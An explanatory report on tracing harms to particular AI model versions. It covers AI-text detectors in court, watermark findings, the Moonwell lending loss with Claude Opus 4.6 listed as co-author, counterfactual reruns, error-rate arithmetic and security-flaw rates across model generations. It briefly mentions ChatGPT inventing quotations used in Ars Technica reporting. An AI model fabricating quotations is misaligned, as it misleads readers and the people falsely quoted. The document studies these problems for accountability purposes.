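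Error rates measured on the wrong material can be misleading. Archer, another law firm, cites a study in which early AI detectors wrongly flagged as many as 61% of essays by non-native English speakers and almost none by native speakers. Even if such a detector caught 80% of AI texts, a positive result on a non-native speaker's essay would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which would raise a 10% probability of AI authorship to 13%. Good laboratory results may not carry over to real cases either. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026) describes a Canadian tool for assessing court evidence. Its algorithms gave encouraging results in the laboratory but did not agree well enough to be useful in two real attempts.

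Recent court decisions involving AI detectors have not settled how accurate the detectors are. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York judge annulled a university's finding that a student had used AI to write an essay. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors classed it as human-written. The judge found that the university had ignored the contrary results, denied the student an adviser and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The professor who made the accusation had also undermined it in an email. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin was reliable. Archer describes another dispute, in which a student was accused partly because of unfamiliar terminology and a state appeals court upheld the university's decision.

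Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) summarises a 404 Media report on a federal criminal case in Texas. In autumn 2026, government lawyers filed results from Pangram, an AI detector, to show that the defence was using AI to write its motions. The results were mixed, and some of the motions already disclosed the use of AI. The judge criticised arguments "so clearly generated by artificial intelligence", but the report mentions no ruling on Pangram's accuracy. A defence lawyer objected that the tool cannot determine who wrote a document or how. The dispute was not about which model version had produced the motions.

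### Wording a finding

A written finding should describe the test, its error rates and the claims it leaves open. For the example with versions A, B and C, it might read:

> The provider's detector found its watermark in the 200-token passage. According to the provider, the test detects 80% of marked passages of this length and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If those rates apply to this passage, the result is about 80 times as probable with the watermark as without it. Editing or deliberate imitation would make the result weaker evidence. The watermark is the same in every version, so it cannot identify which one produced the passage. Version C was released after the passage appeared online, so it is ruled out unless someone had early access. A style test favours version B over version A by a factor of about two, which is too weak to identify B as the source. These tests do not show whether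 a model or a person introduced the disputed statement.

Readers could take "The text is consistent with version B" as an identification, although the text is also consistent with version A. "The detector proves that B wrote the article" would be wrong about both the version and the authorship.

A negative result needs the same care. If an editor has probably changed a quarter of the words, the finding could read: "The detector found no watermark. It would miss most watermarked passages edited this heavily, so the result is only slight evidence against the provider's involvement."

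## Whether the version itself caused the harm

The public history of the code behind the loss at Moonwell, the cryptocurrency lending service, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. It does not show whether the model wrote the faulty part or whether another version would have avoided the error.

### The missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell lets people borrow one cryptocurrency by depositing another as collateral. A program called an oracle reports what each asset is worth. If a borrower's collateral falls too far in value, anyone can repay some of the loan and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation.

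One form of collateral is cbETH, a token backed by the cryptocurrency ether (ETH). In February 2026, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, and one ETH was worth about $1,960. To get the price in dollars, the oracle had to multiply the two:

1.12 × $1,960 ≈ $2,200

On 15 February, Moonwell switched to a new set of oracles, and the one for cbETH skipped the multiplication. It reported the first number as a dollar price, so a token worth $2,200 was priced at $1.12. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, automated traders immediately began repaying about a dollar of debt for each cbETH they took. They took 1,096 cbETH in all, worth about $2.4 million. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in bad debt, or loans with too little collateral to cover them.

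Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, spotted the problem within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH almost to zero. The liquidations continued because any correction to the oracle required a five-day vote and waiting period, as Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* explains.

The faulty change had passed several checks. GitHub Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, human reviewers approved the code, and Moonwell's token holders passed it with 99.1% of the votes cast. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading firm Trading Strategy said the project had automated tests, but none that checked whether a price was plausible. He said a price check of that kind normally catches this sort of error, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

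Two days after the loss, an auditor known as Pashov drew attention to the co-author line. He began his post, quoted by ForkLog, with "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code" and asked whether this was the first hack of its kind. He also said that there is a person behind the AI who checks its work. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he later softened his criticism of the model. He said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and he faulted the project's testing.

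### Whether the model wrote the faulty part

Rekt lists Claude's contributions to the change as fixing a check on a number format, stopping the software from setting up the same oracle twice, removing an unused import and adding a test that prices must be above zero. The list does not include the choice of price feed or the formula for cbETH, so it does not support Rekt's conclusion that "the AI made the error".

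The test that Claude added checked that the price was above zero, so it could not have caught the faulty price of $1.12. A test requiring the new price to be within 10% of the old one would have stopped the upgrade. Claude, Copilot and the human reviewers all worked close to the error without pointing it out. An investigator should record failing to notice a fault separately from introducing it.

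To find out who introduced the fault, an investigator would look for the commit that set up the cbETH oracle and check whether it has the Claude trailer. Khosravani and Mockus similarly distinguish commits that an agent wrote from commits that only have its trailer. Even a trailer on the right commit would not prove that Claude introduced the fault, because the developer may have told Claude which feed to use. The investigator could check this in the session log, if the developer kept it.

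Ohtamaa later gave Claude the same code change and asked it which oracle address was wrong and why. This may show whether Claude can explain the error, but he had already told it that there was one. A fairer test of whether Claude would have caught the error is to ask it for an ordinary review many times and count how often it mentions the missing multiplication.

Moonwell's other losses suggest that its safeguards were weak regardless of who wrote the code. On 10 October 2025, during a market crash, an attacker borrowed tokens that Moonwell's oracles undervalued and sold them for more elsewhere. *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves* (Fechuky), a proposal to Moonwell's token holders, put the resulting bad debt at about $1.7 million. On 4 November, an oracle valued one token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ETH. *Explained* (Behnke, 2025) reports that this left another $3.7 million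 in bad debt. Both losses occurred before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the model cannot have contributed to them.

*Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) describes another loss, in August 2026, when an attacker pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed almost $9 million against it. The October and August attacks exploited market prices, so these cases do not show how often people forget a multiplication. But a limit on implausible prices would probably have blocked both the wrsETH and cbETH prices.

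### Whether the error would have happened anyway

If the model did write the faulty part, the next step is a counterfactual rerun, which repeats the task with another version to see whether the error still occurs. For Moonwell, it could work like this:

1. Restore the project to its state just before the change.
2. Give Opus 4.6 the original prompt, system prompt, tools and settings, and have it do the task 100 times.
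3. Do the same with the alternative version.
4. Run the same test on every result, for example whether the oracle's price for cbETH is within 10% of the market price.

Suppose Opus 4.6 leaves out the multiplication in 30 of 100 runs and the alternative does so in 28 of 100. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% range from about −11 to +15, so there is no good evidence that the choice of version mattered. If the alternative makes the error in only two runs, the difference is 28 points, with a range from about 19 to 37, and the choice of version probably did matter.

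If Opus 4.6 makes no such error in 100 runs, its true error rate on this task is probably below 3%. The investigator should then look more closely at the developer's edits, or check whether the reconstructed prompt differs from the real one.

Whether the version caused the harm can depend on which alternative investigators compare it with. If the developer would otherwise have used the previous Claude version, that version is the right comparison. If the developer would have written the code by hand, investigators would have to give the task to a number of programmers, which is slow and expensive. The alternative should also have existed at the time, and if it is an older model, outsiders may no longer be able to run it.

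Publicity can also make a rerun misleading. A model trained after February 2026 may have learned about Moonwell's mistake from news reports, and an agent with web search could look it up. A later version might therefore avoid the error because of information that wasn't available when the mistake was made.

The same method works for text. To study the false quotations in Ars Technica, investigators could give ChatGPT the blog post and the reporter's question many times, then count the replies that contain invented quotations. They would need the exact question and the model version, and neither is public.

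Without a rerun, the overlap between models' mistakes gives a rough idea of whether another model would have made the same error. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found 17 different vulnerabilities in scripts by ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. ChatGPT's code had 13 of them, nine of which also appeared in code from both Copilot and Gemini. This shows that the models share many weaknesses, but not how often each makes a particular error.

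### From error rates to a single error

Error rates can show whether a new version made a type of harm more common, even if nobody can rerun the original task. Suppose a new version makes an error in 3% of tasks and the old one in 2% of the same tasks. In 10,000 tasks, the new version makes 300 errors and the old one 200, so 100 of the new version's errors are excess:

excess share = (3% − 2%) / 3% = 1/3

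On these figures, there is a one-third chance that a particular error happened because of the new version. The new version would be the more likely explanation only if its error rate were more than double the old version's, or above 4% in this example.

This calculation assumes that only the version differs between the two sets of tasks, and that the new version still makes every error the old one would have made. The second assumption may be wrong, because a new version often fixes some problems and introduces others. If it fixed 100 of the old version's 200 errors but failed on 200 tasks that the old version got right, it would still have 300 errors, and two-thirds of them would be due to the new version. One-third is therefore the minimum, and the true share could in principle be as high as 100%.

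To narrow this range, the investigator needs the rate of the specific error on similar tasks. Rerunning the original task is even better. If the old version almost never makes the error on that task, its 2% average over other tasks matters little.

The calculation also shows why a harmful release can leave no single victim with a strong case. The new version causes at least 100 extra errors in every 10,000 tasks, but if the true number is close to 100, any one of the 300 people affected would probably have experienced the error anyway. A provider or regulator that compares the error rates could still see the problem and withdraw the version.

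### How wrong attribution hides a bad release

To compare rates from real use, investigators need to know which version produced each artifact. Jonathan Corbet gave this as one reason for recording model versions in the Linux kernel. If investigators often assign artifacts to the wrong version, the two groups mix and the versions look more alike than they are.

Suppose people use the old and new versions equally, and investigators assign a quarter of each version's artifacts to the other. The apparent error rates are then:

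new version: 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 2% = 2.75%

old version: 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 3% = 2.25%

The gap falls from 1 percentage point to 0.5. In general, if a share *e* of artifacts is attributed to the wrong version, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2*e*) times its true size. The last column of the table gives the number of artifacts needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of detecting a gap when there is none.

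| Artifacts assigned to the wrong version | Apparent rate, new version | Apparent rate, old version | Gap in percentage points | Artifacts needed per version |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 2.90% | 2.10% | 0.80 | about 6,000 |
| 25% | 2.75% | 2.25% | 0.50 | about 15,000 |
| 33% | 2.67% | 2.33% | 0.33 | about 34,000 |
| 50% | 2.50% | 2.50% | 0 | no number is enough |

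With a style classifier that is right two times in three, like the one used to compare two successive DeepSeek releases, the comparison would need about nine times as many cases as with a perfect classifier. Guessing the version at random would make the bad release impossible to detect.

The table assumes that faulty and faultless artifacts are equally likely to be attributed to the wrong version. If people tend to blame the latest release when something breaks, the errors widen the gap between the versions instead of narrowing it. Suppose investigators attribute every faultless artifact correctly but blame the new version for a quarter of the old version's faulty ones. The apparent fault rate becomes about 3.5% for the new version and 1.5% for the old one, which doubles the gap to two percentage points. An investigator should therefore identify the version in the same way for all artifacts,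 preferably before knowing which ones are faulty.

### Security flaws in successive versions

Researchers can avoid the attribution problem by generating the code themselves. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) compared three successive releases from each of seven model families. They gave 32 models the same 119 programming tasks, spread across five languages, and ran each task 100 times per model, producing 380,800 programs. The prompts did not ask for secure code. The researchers tested whether each program worked, and also ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

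*Broken by Default* (2026) also used matched tasks, giving seven models the same 500 prompts. The table compares pairs of versions from the two studies. The rate is the share of all programs that worked but failed the security test in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study, and the share of programs with a vulnerability in *Broken by Default*. The last column gives the result of the excess-share formula for the version that did worse in each pair.

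| Older and newer version | Older | Newer | Excess share in the worse version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 30% | about 10% | about 68% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | about 10% | 13% | about 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 31% | about 24% | about 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 24% | 28% | about 14% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (*Broken by Default*) | 62.4% | 54.0% | about 13% |

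The excess share is above one half only in the first pair. If a program by GPT-4o had a security flaw, GPT-5 would probably have avoided it, but someone who used GPT-4o in 2024 could not have chosen GPT-5. In the other pairs, most of the flaws could have occurred with either version. The small rises from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro are also uncertain, because Santos de Moura and colleagues tested each later release only against the first in its family.

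The size of the improvement also depends on whether the insecure share is measured among all programs or only those that worked. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the insecure share of all programs fell from 31% to 28%, while the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell much more, from about 45% to 30%. This second measure is often more relevant to someone harmed by published software, since developers rarely publish a program that does not work.

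*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, used the same set of tasks to compare four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. The share of working but insecure programs fell from 36.0% to 14.4% for GPT. It also fell significantly for Claude Sonnet, but not for Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Claude because of this earlier work, so neither study gives a rate for Claude Opus 4.6.

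A new version can introduce a weakness that doesn't show up in averages. GPT-4o's working programs never contained a memory error called an out-of-bounds read, but those of OpenAI's newest models sometimes do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's working programs very rarely contained integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made this error more often than any of the other latest models tested. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined most closely.

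In one case, the researchers traced the rise to a specific change in behaviour. Earlier models solved a search task by looking for plain text. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search term as a pattern to interpret, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that uses up the computer's resources. For someone harmed by this flaw, that change would be better evidence that the version mattered than the version's average flaw rate.

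Other weaknesses hardly depend on the version. Almost every model wrote messages into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. If a program has this flaw, another version would very probably have produced it too. These results for individual weaknesses are somewhat uncertain, because several come from only one or two tasks.

Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, runs its own scanner on code from many models. In the *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), OpenAI's new reasoning models passed 65–70% of security tasks, up from 50–60% for earlier generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly lower than their predecessors. The *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports an overall pass rate of 55% across more than 150 models. This kind of scanner looks for known insecure patterns and does not attack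 the running program, so its rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

A study funded by the security company Checkmarx likewise found that models' ability to write working code had improved much faster than the security of that code. SecurityBrief reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models solved 83–95% of 200 coding tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation. Only 24–36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test for.

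### Prompts, tools, tasks and users

A difference in flaw rates may have causes other than the version, such as the prompt. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests, about 80% of working Python programs were insecure on tasks that involved loading data from YAML, a file format. Most of them used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. None of the working JavaScript programs had this flaw, because their loader is safe by default. If users of a new version wrote more Python, this flaw could become more common even if the new version wrote code the same way as the old one.

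Settings and tools can also differ. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ran at a temperature of 1 in that study because OpenAI's API allowed no other value, while the other models ran at 0.8. Veracode reported that GPT-5 passed 70% of the company's security tasks, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason before answering, passed 52%. The name "GPT-5" alone in a record could therefore refer to either of two models with very different flaw rates.

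*Occasionally Secure* (2024) compared nine chatbot platforms over time, using 450 code samples for online shops. A change in its results could come from the model or from the rest of the product. IOActive's *The Security Gap in AI Generated Code* (2026) deals with this by testing separately for the effects of the surrounding application, the temperature and how strongly the prompt asks for security.

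*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found more vulnerabilities in code by GPT-4o than in code by the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper warns that training data and tuning had also changed between generations, so the age of a model may not explain the difference. This caveat matters less for tracing a harm than for explaining why GPT-4o did worse, because the training data and tuning are part of what makes GPT-4o a different version.

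A model can also look safe because it often writes no code. In *SecDrift* (2026), 1.8% of DeepSeek R1's code samples were vulnerable, compared with up to 16.1% for other models. But R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts. If it tended to skip the difficult ones, its rate can't be fairly compared with that of a model that attempted them all.

In data from real use, differences in task difficulty and user skill distort comparisons between versions the most. Suppose two versions each make errors in 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If a quarter of the old version's tasks are hard, its overall error rate is 2%. If people trust the new version with more difficult work and half its tasks are hard, its rate is 3%. These are the same rates as in the earlier example, but here none of the new version's errors are excess. Inexperienced users could have a similar effect if they write vaguer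 prompts or check the results less carefully.

An investigator can reduce these problems by comparing errors within groups of similar tasks and users. In this example, the difference would disappear once the easy and hard tasks were counted separately. The provider can do better by randomly assigning users to the old or new version during a gradual release. The two groups would then have similar tasks and skills on average, and the request logs would record which version produced each output. With error rates of 2% and 3%, about 3,800 checked tasks per version would usually be enough to detect the difference.
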